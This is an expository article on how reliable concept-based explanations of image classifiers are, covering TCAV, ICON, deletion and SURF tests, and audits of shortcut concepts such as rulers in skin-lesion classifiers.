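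Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the training data, and offer a way to check this. They replaced the classifier's final layer with a new one, trained on only the probe images to reproduce the classifier's own predictions. The new layer agreed with the original on 75.7% of images for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier whose probe images came from the same source as its training data. An explanation that uses only the concept labels will probably agree with the classifier less often than the new layer did.

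Later work supports the general finding and extends it to the negative images, which don't show the concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fitted CAVs for a skin lesion classifier and found that the choice of negatives can substantially change what a CAV means. If the negatives for "irregular streaks" are random lesions, the CAV has to separate irregular streaks from everything else, including regular streaks. But if the negatives are lesions without streaks, the CAV may mostly represent streaks in general.

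The bird experiments by Schnoor and colleagues show a related problem. Some attributes are much more common in certain species, so a CAV fitted on all the images can partly represent the species. When the researchers balanced the species, the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity sometimes changed considerably. Graded votes can't correct this, because a CAV can be estimated precisely and still point in the wrong direction. Neither study repeats the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal on a newer classifier, so the evidence for the size of that effect still comes from a single ResNet18.

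### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" seems natural if a network first recognises the objects and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the objects are easier to recognise than the room. They trained linear models to predict Broden's concepts from the activations of a ResNet18, and compared these models' performance with the scene classifier's performance on its own classes. They measured both by normalised average precision, which is higher when a model ranks images with the concept or class above images without it, and which treats all concepts and classes as equally rare.

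The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the birds' attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the top five concepts in its explanation ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet". Each of the ten scenes examined had at least one top concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself.

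The comparison favours the classes because all the scene classifier's layers were trained on the scene labels in Places365, while each concept was predicted by only a linear model on top of existing activations, sometimes trained with little more than ten positive examples. Some concepts may score badly because they have few labels or refer to small objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used activations from a network trained on Places365, so the choice of network is less likely to explain the gap.

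If a linear model can barely detect "screen door" in the activations, the CAV for "screen door" will be close to an arbitrary direction, and its rank won't mean much. In the skin classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for clinical signs were only 50–65% accurate with random negatives, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with negatives that lacked the sign, so how learnable a concept appears depends partly on the probe images. CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were 80–90% accurate. A report on this classifier would therefore have a much better estimate for rulers than for the clinical signs dermatologists care about.

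### A different layer

A TCAV score can depend on the choice of layer, because each CAV belongs to only one layer of the network. Nicolson and colleagues trained a classifier on simple artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, even though they could recognise each shape from the activations of every layer with more than 93% accuracy.

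They found a similar effect in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. In a late layer, stripes appeared to count towards the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes for these classes. Again, every layer they tested encoded stripes well, with an accuracy above 96%.

To measure how common this is, they compared each layer's TCAV score with the average score of random CAVs in that layer:

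layer consistency = |2 × (share of layers where the concept scores above random − 0.5)|

This score is 1 if the influence has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers split evenly. With four layers, it is 0.5 if one layer differs from the other three. For 16 concepts and 6 classes in the ResNet50, the mean was 0.868. The layers split evenly for only 2.1% of the concept-class combinations, but 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less. For the artificial images, these shares were 5.5% and 23%.

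So layers usually agree on whether a concept counts for or against a class, but they may still rank concepts differently. If stripes score 0.9 and grass 0.7 in one layer, and stripes score 0.6 and grass 0.8 in another, both concepts count for the class in both layers. Their consistency is therefore perfect, but their order reverses.

More runs won't remove the disagreement between layers, because it isn't sampling noise. Nicolson and colleagues show mathematically that two CAVs in different layers can have exactly the same effect on the network only if the computation between the layers has a very particular form, which is unlikely in trained networks. They also searched the later layer for a direction that would match the earlier layer's CAV. The best one matched better than the later layer's ordinary CAV, but not exactly. They suspect that different layers represent different aspects of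 a concept. If that is right, averaging scores over layers would combine measurements of different things, and it is better to print the layers' scores side by side. Concept-Aware Explainability uses only the last convolutional layer, so its reports can't reveal such a disagreement.

### What a report should print

All of this suggests a few additions to the usual list of concepts and scores.

- **An interval for each score.** For TCAV, the analyst can compute it from repeated runs. For a method without a random step, the analyst can resample the probe images with replacement, recompute the whole report each time, and record how much the scores and ranks move.
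- **Groups of tied concepts.** In the example with scores of 0.70 and 0.66, the 95% interval for the difference after ten runs is 0.04 ± 0.044. This includes zero, so the two concepts should share a rank. If a concept ties with both of its neighbours but they don't tie with each other, a range such as "rank 2 to 4" is clearer than a group.
- **The number of concepts tested, with a correction for it.** If 200 concepts all had a true score of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.05, the highest observed score would be about 0.64 on average, and the top of the list would look meaningful. Testing each concept at the 5% level would also produce about ten false discoveries. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For an average over ten runs, it widens the interval around a score from about ± 0.03 to ± 0.06.
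- **The probe dataset and the layer.** The entry for the probe dataset should include the negative images, the number of examples for each concept, and how accurately the CAV recognises the concept on new images. Where a second labelled dataset exists, the analyst should print both rankings, because no interval computed from one dataset covers the difference between the two.

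## Does a high rank mean that the classifier relies on the concept?

A high rank doesn't show that the classifier relies on a concept, even if repeating the analysis gives the same order. Repetition only deals with sampling noise. A concept can come first on every run because its filters respond to everything, because the list has several names for nearly the same thing, or because the concept often appears alongside something that the classifier does use, which may not be on the list. An analyst can detect some of these problems from activations alone, but testing for reliance usually means changing something and measuring the effect on the output.

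### Filters that respond to everything

Suppose one filter averages 0.90 on sand and 0.88 on everything else, while another averages 0.50 on sand and 0.05 on everything else. The second filter distinguishes sand much better, but Gurkan and colleagues' Concept-Aware Explainability ranks the first one higher for sand because it sorts filters only by their mean score on the concept.

The first filter also affects the reports, because it is highly active on every photograph and so will often be among the 20 most active filters. If sand is on the filter's list of 30 concepts, it then adds a point to sand whether the photograph shows a beach or a car park. The second filter would add a point mostly when the photograph contains sand, but only if an activation of 0.50 puts it in the top 20.

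Using the variance of each filter's scores as well could make things worse. A filter whose output barely changes between photographs has a very low variance, which Gurkan and colleagues would interpret as certainty. What the ranking lacks is a comparison with places that don't show sand, for example:

d = (mean on sand − mean elsewhere) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 0.05 for the first filter and 0.25 for the second, their d values are 0.4 and 1.8, so the second filter now ranks higher.

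A rougher correction needs no new measurements, because the method already has each filter's mean for all 200 concepts. An analyst could subtract the filter's average over the 200 concepts from each of these means. This wouldn't change the order of concepts on a filter's own list, but it would change which filters are on the list for sand. Gurkan and colleagues don't report how many filters are unselective, so it's hard to tell how much either correction would change the beach reports.

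### Several names for the same filters

In the street report, truck (75%), van (70%) and car (60%) take all of the top three places, although cars are the only vehicles there. Gurkan and colleagues measure this kind of redundancy with a similarity score. If F₁ and F₂ are the lists of 30 filters for two concepts, then

similarity = (number of filters on both F₁ and F₂) / 30

Two random lists from 512 filters would share 30 × 30/512 ≈ 1.8 filters on average, which is a similarity of about 0.06. The most similar pair in each network is far above this:

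| Network | Most similar pair | Shared filters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18-Places365 | windowpane, blind | 28 of 30 | 93% |
| VGG16-Places365 | street light, traffic light | 26 of 30 | 87% |
| ResNet18-ImageNet | sofa, ottoman | 28 of 30 | 93% |
| VGG16-ImageNet | door, door frame | 27 of 30 | 90% |

When two concepts have a high similarity, the score of one nearly determines the score of the other. Truck's 75% means that 15 of the selected filters are on truck's list. If truck and van have a similarity of 0.9, only 3 of truck's 30 filters are missing from van's list, so at least 12 of the 15 are on it too. Van would then score at least 60% without any further evidence of a van, assuming that van is also on those filters' own lists. The three vehicle entries are therefore closer to one observation than to three, and their order depends on differences of one or two filters.

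Merging similar concepts, as Gurkan and colleagues suggest, is reasonable for windowpanes and blinds. It makes less sense for trucks and vans, because ImageNet has a class called "moving van" and an auditor might want to know whether a network can tell the two apart. Another option is to count each filter only once. Once 15 of the 20 filters are counted for truck, only 5 remain for the other concepts, so van could score at most 25% and a road or a building could rank higher. But truck would still rank first for a street without trucks.

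Similarity scores also can't show whether two lists overlap because of the network or because of the probe photographs.

### Correlated concepts and missing ones

Sand and sea often appear in the same photographs. Suppose the amounts of sand and sea in the probe images have a correlation of 0.8, and a layer encodes only the sea. A linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations, could still explain 0.8² = 64% of the variation in sand by detecting the sea. CAVs have the same weakness.

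*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) argues that this comes from scoring each concept separately. ICON scores all the concepts together and measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each one explains, given the others. The calculation also includes the outcome, which is each image's correct label. The remaining variance is counted as unexplained.

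ICON works on one layer at a time:

1. Put all activations, concept labels and outcomes on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find a weighted combination of the activations and a weighted combination of the concepts and outcome that vary together as much as possible. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. Subtract what this pair of combinations accounts for and look for another pair, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
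4. Divide the variance that each pair explains among the concepts and the outcome, and add up the shares over all pairs.

Step 4 needs a rule for variance that two concepts share. ICON ranks the variables in each pair by their weights. The one with the largest weight gets all the variance it can explain, and each later one gets only what it adds. Suppose sea alone explains 60% of the variance in a combination of activations, sand alone explains 50%, and the two together explain 65%. If sea has the larger weight, it gets 60%, sand gets 5%, and 35% remains unexplained. Scoring them separately would give a total of 110%. The rule is similar to counting each filter only once in the street report.

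The unexplained share is useful when the list lacks a concept. Nothing in the alligator lizard report indicated that "reptile" was missing, whereas ICON can at least show that the listed concepts account for little of the variation in a layer.

### How well ICON works

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated brain-like images, in which they could change one property at a time and measure how much of each layer's variance it caused. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the networks' activations and the other 85 had a true importance of zero. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 concepts and 500 images. An error of 0 means that a method recovered the true shares of variance exactly, and an error of 1 means complete disagreement.

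| Layer | ICON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The tests compared ICON with seven other methods, including linear probes and two kinds of CAV. Of these, partial R² did best at the last hidden layer and the output. It is a standard statistic that, like ICON, scores each concept after accounting for the others. ICON's main advantage was with irrelevant concepts that correlate with relevant ones. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance given to such concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and at most 1.2 with ICON. ICON also needed fewer images. At the last hidden layer, its error levelled off after about 250, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to reach the same error. Few medical datasets have that many images with concept labels.

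The second test used real photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained ten classifiers, one for each level. ICON's importance for the microscope at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all listed concepts and classes. They then explained the classifier trained without the microscope, using nine probe datasets in which the microscope was increasingly correlated with melanoma. The correct importance was zero each time. ICON's figure stayed under 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's reached 12%.

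The early layers of this clean classifier encoded the microscope because it was visible in the probe images, but the later layers filtered it out. In a classifier trained with the microscope in 40% of its melanoma images, the microscope kept a large share through to the output. Comparing layers therefore gives better evidence than looking at a single layer, and ICON makes this easier because its shares are always on the same scale.

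Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two networks for brain scans, where nobody knows which concepts the networks actually rely on. The first identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and ICON attributed its final layer mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, although the smaller training set could explain some of the fall.

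The second network estimated a person's age. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its estimates to true age and less than 1% to the few other concepts with any measurable share, leaving about 22% unexplained. After age, a linear probe gave its highest score to employment status, which varies with age but isn't directly visible in a brain scan. A statistical test then checked whether the estimates depend on a concept once age and seven other concepts are held fixed. Three concepts passed, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. This agreement is encouraging but not very surprising, because the test and ICON both control for the other concepts. A separate check, on scans chosen to be unusual in one concept, found no significant effect for any of the six concepts it covered.

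### What ICON assumes

ICON assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. If the layer encodes a concept nonlinearly, part of that concept's variance ends up in the unexplained share. A large unexplained share can mean either that a concept is missing from the list or that a listed concept is encoded nonlinearly, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell which. The unexplained share also can't show which concept is missing.

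The rule for shared variance is also a choice. When two concepts always occur together, no calculation on the same images can show which one the network responds to. Crediting the stronger concept reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a real shortcut. If nearly all the melanoma images in a probe dataset show a ruler, few others do, and the classifier relies on the ruler, the rule might give most of the ruler's credit to the outcome "melanoma". The skin tests don't show how likely this is, because the microscope-reliant classifiers were tested on a probe dataset with the lens in only 10% of melanoma images, and the strong correlations with melanoma appeared only with the clean classifier.

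The third assumption matters most for reliance. ICON uses variance as a stand-in for use, but the next layer can ignore much of what a layer encodes. For example, suppose a layer has ten activations, nine that follow the amount of sky and one that follows the amount of sand. Sky gets 90% of the variance and sand gets 10%. If the "beach" output uses only the tenth activation, the classifier relies entirely on sand to predict "beach". The simulation doesn't test this assumption, because the researchers also defined a concept's true importance as its share of variance.

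At the output, the gap between how much variance a concept explains and how much the classifier uses it is much smaller, because variation in the output is what an auditor wants to explain. But partial R² was as accurate as ICON there. ICON is more helpful for following a concept through the hidden layers and choosing what to test next, and Rane and colleagues recommend using it this way.

### Removing concepts from the activations

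A more direct test removes a concept and measures the output. One version, called deletion, removes concepts in ranked order and records how quickly the class output falls. Suppose the output is 5 × dirt + 3 × ski pants + 1 × sky, with one unit of each. Removing them in that order takes the output from 9 to 4, then 1, then 0. Removing sky, then dirt, then ski pants takes it from 9 to 8, then 3, then 0. The first order is the better ranking because the output falls faster. Another version, called insertion, adds concepts back and records how quickly the output rises.

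Fel and colleagues used such tests in *CRAFT* to compare two rankings of the same discovered concepts, one by total Sobol index and one by TCAV score. They expected TCAV to do worse because it uses gradients, which are noisy in neural networks and become noisier the further a layer is from the output. The Sobol index instead uses many random reductions of the concept coefficients, some of them large. Fel reports in his thesis that the Sobol ranking did better on both deletion and insertion in tests on more than 100,000 images.

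This is good evidence that Sobol indices predict the effect of removing a concept better than TCAV scores do. The result is partly expected, though, because deleting a concept, like computing Sobol indices, involves reducing coefficients and measuring the output, whereas TCAV scores concern only tiny changes.

The Sobol index also has no sign, so a concept that strongly lowers the class output, as "yellow" does for the indigo bunting, can have as high an index as one that raises it. An auditor who sees a high index could therefore conclude that the classifier chose a label because of a concept that actually counted against it.

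Kumar and Ahuja (2026) raise more general objections to deletion in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the computer vision conference CVPR. They argue that deletion is too unreliable to measure faithfulness at all, for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete exactly one concept. Setting a coefficient to zero may leave some of the concept behind or damage others. Second, the altered activations may be unlike any that a real image produces. A network can behave unpredictably on such activations, so a large change in the output might only show that the activations were strange. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work on heatmaps in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on such unrealistic inputs and thereby hid its dependence on features it shouldn't have used.

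The second objection seems much weaker for the last hidden layer. The class outputs are weighted sums of that layer's activations, so even unusual activations change them predictably. The objection is serious for earlier layers, where an analyst should at least check that removing random directions of the same size has a much smaller effect than removing the concept's direction.

### Minimal sets of concepts

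Removing concepts one at a time can fail to show that a classifier relies on a concept if another concept can take its place. Suppose a classifier outputs "street" if it detects either a car or a truck, and a photograph shows both. Removing only the car or only the truck doesn't change the output, so the classifier appears to use neither.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, avoid this by looking for sets of concepts. They compute two kinds:

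- **A sufficient set** preserves the label when all other listed concepts are erased. In the street example, {car} and {truck} are both sufficient.
- **A necessary set** changes the label when it is erased and everything else stays. Here the only one is {car, truck}.

Both kinds must be minimal, so no concept can be dropped from the set.

The method gets its concept directions from CLIP's text encoder, using a learned linear mapping between CLIP and the classifier. It erases a concept by removing the activations' component in that concept's direction. Checking every combination would take too long, since a list of 20 concepts has more than a million subsets. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the label away from the original one. Under this assumption, testing whether a set of concepts is sufficient takes a single run through the classifier's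 final part. They report evidence that the assumption mostly holds, but it can fail for concepts that count against a class. For example, if a bird keeps the label "indigo bunting" only while "yellow" is erased, restoring "yellow" changes the label.

The method was tested on a ResNet18, a VGG19 and CLIP itself, using ordinary object photographs and satellite images. A few small sets of concepts accounted for most of the images on which a classifier behaved the same way, and these sets also applied to new images. The concept "harbour" was sufficient for some images of ships, and "forest" was sufficient for some images of deer.

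These results may be evidence that the classifier relies on the background, but whether a concept is "sufficient" depends on the concept list and the form of erasure. One of the three forms tested removes the listed concepts while keeping the activations as close as possible to the original. Any part of the ship that isn't named on the list can then remain, and "harbour" is sufficient only in combination with whatever is left. Erasing every listed concept, including "harbour", would be a useful control. If the label is still "ship", the list doesn't contain what the classifier needs.

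Canizales and colleagues note that erasing one concept can also affect others. Their sets can therefore show whether the label changes under a particular erasure, which is much more than an association score can show, but not whether the label would do the same if the harbour were missing from the photograph.

### Editing the concept out of the picture

An analyst can test this by changing the photograph. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, asked an image-generating model, GPT-Image-1, to remove a concept from a picture and otherwise keep it as similar as possible. They covered 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, and paired each with a relevant ImageNet class, such as "dotted" with "dalmatian". For four networks, they measured

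drop = P(class | original picture) − P(class | edited picture)

They also computed TCAV and a related importance score before and after the edit. They mainly wanted to find out whether generated pictures of a concept can replace real ones when fitting CAVs, and they conclude that this still has considerable problems. The editing step is useful here because it tests the whole classifier on something close to a photograph, without needing a CAV, a choice of layer or a way to erase activations.

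The weak point of this method is the image edit. In one of their examples, the image model removes the grass, the spherical shape or the plastic from a picture of a golf ball. Removing the grass is a fairly clean test of whether the classifier relies on the background, although the image model might also change the lighting or the texture. A golf ball that isn't round is hardly a golf ball, so a drop in probability after removing the spherical shape wouldn't show that the classifier relies on something it shouldn't.

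Astolfi and colleagues treat the removal as successful if larger drops in probability go with larger drops in the importance score. This is a sensible way to check the edits if the importance score is trustworthy. An analyst can't use the same check to test the score, because low agreement might come from bad edits or from a bad score.

A control edit would help separate the effect of removing a concept from the side effects of editing. Suppose removing the grass lowers the probability of "golf ball" from 0.90 to 0.60, and removing something irrelevant of similar size lowers it from 0.90 to 0.75. The grass then accounts for a drop of about 0.15, and the other 0.15 is probably a side effect of editing. People should also look at the edited pictures to confirm that the concept is gone.

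### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test that changes nothing about the image or its activations. If a set of concepts with importance scores really describes how a classifier works, it should be possible to calculate the classifier's outputs from it. Their measure, SURF, does this in the simplest way. For class i and concepts 1 to K,

predicted output for class i = Σ (importance of concept k for class i) × (amount of concept k in the image)

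SURF then converts the predicted outputs into probabilities and compares them with the classifier's probabilities for all classes. The error for an image is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the classifier gives 0.9 to "beach" and 0.1 to "desert", and the explanation implies 0.6 and 0.4, the error is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The error ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1.

The researchers checked the measure on explanations of known quality. The explanation given by the weights of the classifier's final layer had an error of 0, as it should. The same explanation with random importances had an error of 0.862, and a completely random one had an error of 0.883. An older measure gave a perfect score to the version with random importances, because its formula doesn't use the importances.

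That version also predicted the right top class for 97.5% of images. So an explanation can reproduce nearly all of a classifier's labels and still have meaningless importance scores. We learn less from the check about rankings within a class, because the perfect explanation here has only one direction per class, which leaves nothing to rank.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet50 trained to recognise about a hundred kinds of object:

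| Method | How it finds concepts | SURF probability error | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | few active directions per image | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | several directions per concept, with image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | several directions per concept | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | non-negative factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | non-negative factorisation, Sobol indices | 0.878 | 90.6% |
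| C-SHAP | directions that preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven is faithful. By this measure, CRAFT does about as badly as a random explanation, which seems to conflict with its good results on deletion.

The two results are compatible, because SURF and deletion test different things. Sobol indices are shares of variance, and SURF uses them as weights in a sum. In the earlier example, an output of 3 × dirt + 1 × ski pants had indices of 0.9 and 0.1. The indices rank the two concepts correctly, but using them as weights gives 0.9 × dirt + 0.1 × ski pants, which is the wrong output. Outputs that are too small also make the probabilities too even, which would produce a large error while the right class often stays on top, as in CRAFT's row.

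Scale probably isn't the whole explanation. SURF's companion measure compares the order of all the classes, which a uniform change of scale wouldn't affect. On that measure, CRAFT's rank correlation was only 0.07 and the sparse autoencoder's was 0.37. Kumar and Ahuja suggest another cause, that most of these methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "parachute" may then give nonsense on a picture of a piano. This matters a lot for explaining why the classifier chose "parachute" over "piano", but less for ranking the concepts within "parachute".

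A low SURF error is therefore strong evidence that the numbers in an explanation account for the output, but a high error doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. SURF also works only on the final layer and can't measure whether people understand the concepts. Adding more concepts doesn't reliably help, since only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew.

This test is impossible with the beach reports because they give a score for each concept in each photograph but not the concept's importance for any class. "Sand 85%" means the same thing whether sand counts for "beach", against it or not at all, so the reports don't contain enough information to calculate an output.

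### Comparing with random concepts

A report can look convincing to an expert and still be no better than a random selection of concepts. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested this with classifiers of tissue slides. Their concept list has 989 terms for things a pathologist might see. For each of 11 classes from six organs, a language model turned the highest-scoring concepts into a short description. Another language model compared this with a reference description approved by pathologists, giving an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

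| Way of scoring concepts | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| random concepts | 0.09 |
| similarity to every concept | 0.11 |
| similarity, keeping the top 25 per image tile | 0.31 |
| sparse scoring of each image tile | 0.47 |
| sparse scoring of the whole slide | 0.50 |

Scoring every concept by its similarity to the image was not detectably better than chance (p = 0.58). With only 11 classes, the test could have missed a small advantage, but a method that beats random concepts by 0.02 isn't much use anyway. Lazard and colleagues think the similarity scores failed because they activate many related concepts at once, which is the same redundancy as in the street report. Sparse scoring instead selects a few concepts that together account for the image, but it was less accurate for individual concepts on representative patches of tissue.

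The automatic judge seems adequate, since its scores correlated at 0.87 with a pathologist's. But the benchmark gives higher scores to descriptions that match what pathologists already know about a disease. If a classifier relied on a stain that one hospital uses, a faithful report would name the stain and get a low score. Comparison with the random baseline can rule out a method that adds no information, but a good score doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the concept.

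The same idea works better with a test that involves the output. An analyst can remove the top five concepts from the activations, then repeatedly remove five random concepts from the same list, matching the size of the change in the activations each time. If removing the top five lowers the class output by 2.0 and removing random sets lowers it by 1.8 on average, the top five matter only slightly more than other concepts on the list. If random sets lower it by only 0.2, the output depends much more on the top five than on the rest of the list, at least under that form of removal.

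## How can an auditor use such a report, and what will it miss?

An auditor can use a concept report to choose which concepts to test, then use the test results to decide whether the classifier is suitable for its intended use. This works much better for shortcuts the auditor already suspects than for ones nobody has thought of.

Skin-lesion classifiers are a good example because dermatologists have a published rule for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and researchers have already documented many shortcuts in the photographs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) covers most of the steps of an audit, using a VGG16 trained to separate melanomas from other skin lesions.

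### Writing down the concepts first

The auditor starts by listing the concepts that would be valid reasons for a diagnosis and those that wouldn't. The valid ones here come from the dermatologists' ABCDE rule:

| Letter | What doctors check | Concept that Dreyer and colleagues looked for |
|---|---|---|
| A | asymmetry | asymmetric lesion |
| B | border | ragged border |
| C | colour | blue-white veil |
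| D | diameter | large lesion |
| E | evolving | crusty surface |

They also listed signs of harmless lesions, such as a regular border. They classed hairs, band-aids, red skin, rulers, dark image corners and skin markings as invalid concepts.

The auditor should write the list before reading the report, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards. An auditor who has already seen that "red skin" ranks high might decide that inflammation is medically relevant.

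Some entries are less simple than they look in the table. "Evolving" means that a lesion changes over time, which a single photograph can't show, so a crusty surface is at best a rough substitute. A ruler could help a classifier judge the diameter. An auditor who still counts the ruler as invalid should give the reason in the list, for example that the same lesion should get the same diagnosis with or without a ruler. The list should also state which class each valid concept may count towards.

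### Computing the report

SemanticLens labels a network's units with the help of an image-text model. For the skin classifier, this was a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. The method has four steps:

1. For each unit, find the probe images that activate it most, and crop them to the part that the unit responds to.
2. Run the crops through the image-text model and average the results. The unit now has a position in the same space as the model's texts.
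3. Compare this position with the text for each concept on the list.
4. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the classifier's predictions.

Step 3 gives each unit two alignment scores, one for the valid concepts and one for the invalid ones. Each score is the best match on that list, corrected for how well the unit matches a text that names no concept:

alignment = max over concepts c of [sim(c, unit) − sim(empty text, unit)]

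Here sim is cosine similarity. Suppose a unit's best match among the invalid concepts is "ruler", with a similarity of 0.31, and its best match among the valid ones is "ragged border", with 0.22. Its similarity to the empty text is 0.24. Its alignment is then 0.07 with the invalid concepts and −0.02 with the valid ones, so the auditor would treat it as a ruler unit.

Step 4 is important because labels alone show only association. Labels can also describe a unit poorly when it responds to more than one concept. For example, a unit that responds to both rulers and hairs gets an average position that may match neither text well. Dreyer and colleagues found several units with more than one meaning in another VGG16, trained on ImageNet, and such units generally lowered the model's alignment scores.

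The auditor also has to document the probe dataset, including how many images of each class show each concept. A unit's label comes from the images that activate it most, so if no probe image shows a ruler, no unit can get the label "ruler" for the right reason.

### Flagging concepts

The auditor flags any invalid concept that ranks high and any valid concept that is missing. In the skin classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found units that respond to measurement scales, blue band-aids and red skin. Red skin and band-aids contributed strongly to the label "other", and scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

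A flag isn't enough to reject a classifier, because nearly every classifier would get at least one. Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 classes in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and found that in every class, some important units responded to background or invalid concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

Missing concepts are harder to interpret. No unit in the ResNet50 matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest that more training data might help. But a concept can also seem to be missing because the probe images don't show it, because the network spreads it over several units, or because the image-text model doesn't recognise it. If "ragged border" were missing from the skin report, the auditor should first check whether the classifier's output changes when the border does.

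### Testing each flag

Dreyer and colleagues tested their flags by adding artefacts to clean photographs. They cut rulers and plasters out of real images and pasted them into others, and they gave some photographs a reddish tint. They used these images to compare two repairs:

- **Removing units.** They removed the 40 units that they had linked to artefacts, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer.
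- **Retraining.** They removed training images with artefacts, then retrained the network while adding artefacts to images at random.

Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on images without artefacts, for example from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanomas. Retraining made the classifier much less sensitive to artefacts, but removing the units helped only a little. After the removal, a red tint still reduced its accuracy on non-melanomas by over 20%.

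Removing the units labelled "red skin" did not remove most of the effect, so the classifier must also have responded to the tint through units that had other labels or none. The report missed this part of the response.

The direction of the effect is odd too. The report linked red skin to "other", so a red tint should have pushed photographs towards "other" and improved accuracy on non-melanomas. Perhaps the tint also changed the colour of the lesions, or the remaining units associated red with melanoma. An auditor who writes down the expected direction before each test will notice such results.

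Concepts can also have a larger effect in combination. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that showed a palm tree, a cart, an Indian person or all three, but no ox. They then measured the AUC, which here is the probability that the "ox" output is higher for a random real photograph of an ox than for a random generated picture. The AUC was above 0.98 when each picture showed one concept, but fell to 0.91 when each showed all three, and "ox" was then among the classifier's top five labels for more than half of the pictures. Testing each flagged concept separately would have made the problem look minor.

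The second kind of test compares error rates on real images with and without the concept. The auditor should do this separately for each class, as in this invented example with 100 photographs in each group:

| | Harmless lesions labelled "melanoma" | Melanomas missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| with a ruler | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| without a ruler | 12% | 28% | 20% |

The total error rate is the same in both rows, but the classifier misses nearly three times as many melanomas when there is no ruler. This could be a serious problem in a clinic that doesn't use rulers.

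The table alone doesn't show that the ruler is responsible. Doctors may place rulers beside larger lesions, which could be easier to recognise as melanomas. Pasting a ruler into photographs that lack one would help separate the effect of the ruler from that of lesion size. The two tests work best together, because artificial edits can have side effects and real photographs can differ in many ways.

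Error rates also can't reveal a shortcut if the test images include no exceptions to it. Choi and Lim (2025) point out in *ConceptScope* that if every test photograph of a bird shows the ocean, the classifier can rely on the ocean without making more mistakes. Similarly, filling in the second row of the table requires melanomas photographed without a ruler.

### Findings about the model and about its data

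The finding that rulers are more common in melanoma photographs describes the data, while the finding that adding a ruler raises the melanoma output describes the model. Either can be true without the other, and they call for different responses.

ConceptScope is a method for the first kind of finding. Choi and Lim train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and use it to discover concepts in a labelled image collection. They divide the concepts for each class into three types. Target concepts, such as a sea turtle's shell, are needed to recognise the class. Context concepts appear with the class but aren't needed to recognise it. Bias concepts are context concepts especially strong in that class. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater.

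To separate target from context, the method hides the part of each image that shows the concept, then does the reverse and hides everything else. CLIP scores how well each version matches the class name. The method computes

necessity = average of (score of full image / score without the concept)

sufficiency = average of (score with only the concept / score of full image)

and takes the mean of the two. Suppose a turtle photograph scores 0.30. It scores 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell, so the shell gets (1.5 + 0.9)/2 = 1.2. If the photograph scores 0.29 without the beach and 0.15 with only the beach, the beach gets about 0.77. The shell would probably count as a target and the beach as context.

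All of these scores come from CLIP, so they don't show what the audited classifier does. They also depend on CLIP's associations. If CLIP strongly linked beaches with turtles, the beach could even count as a target concept.

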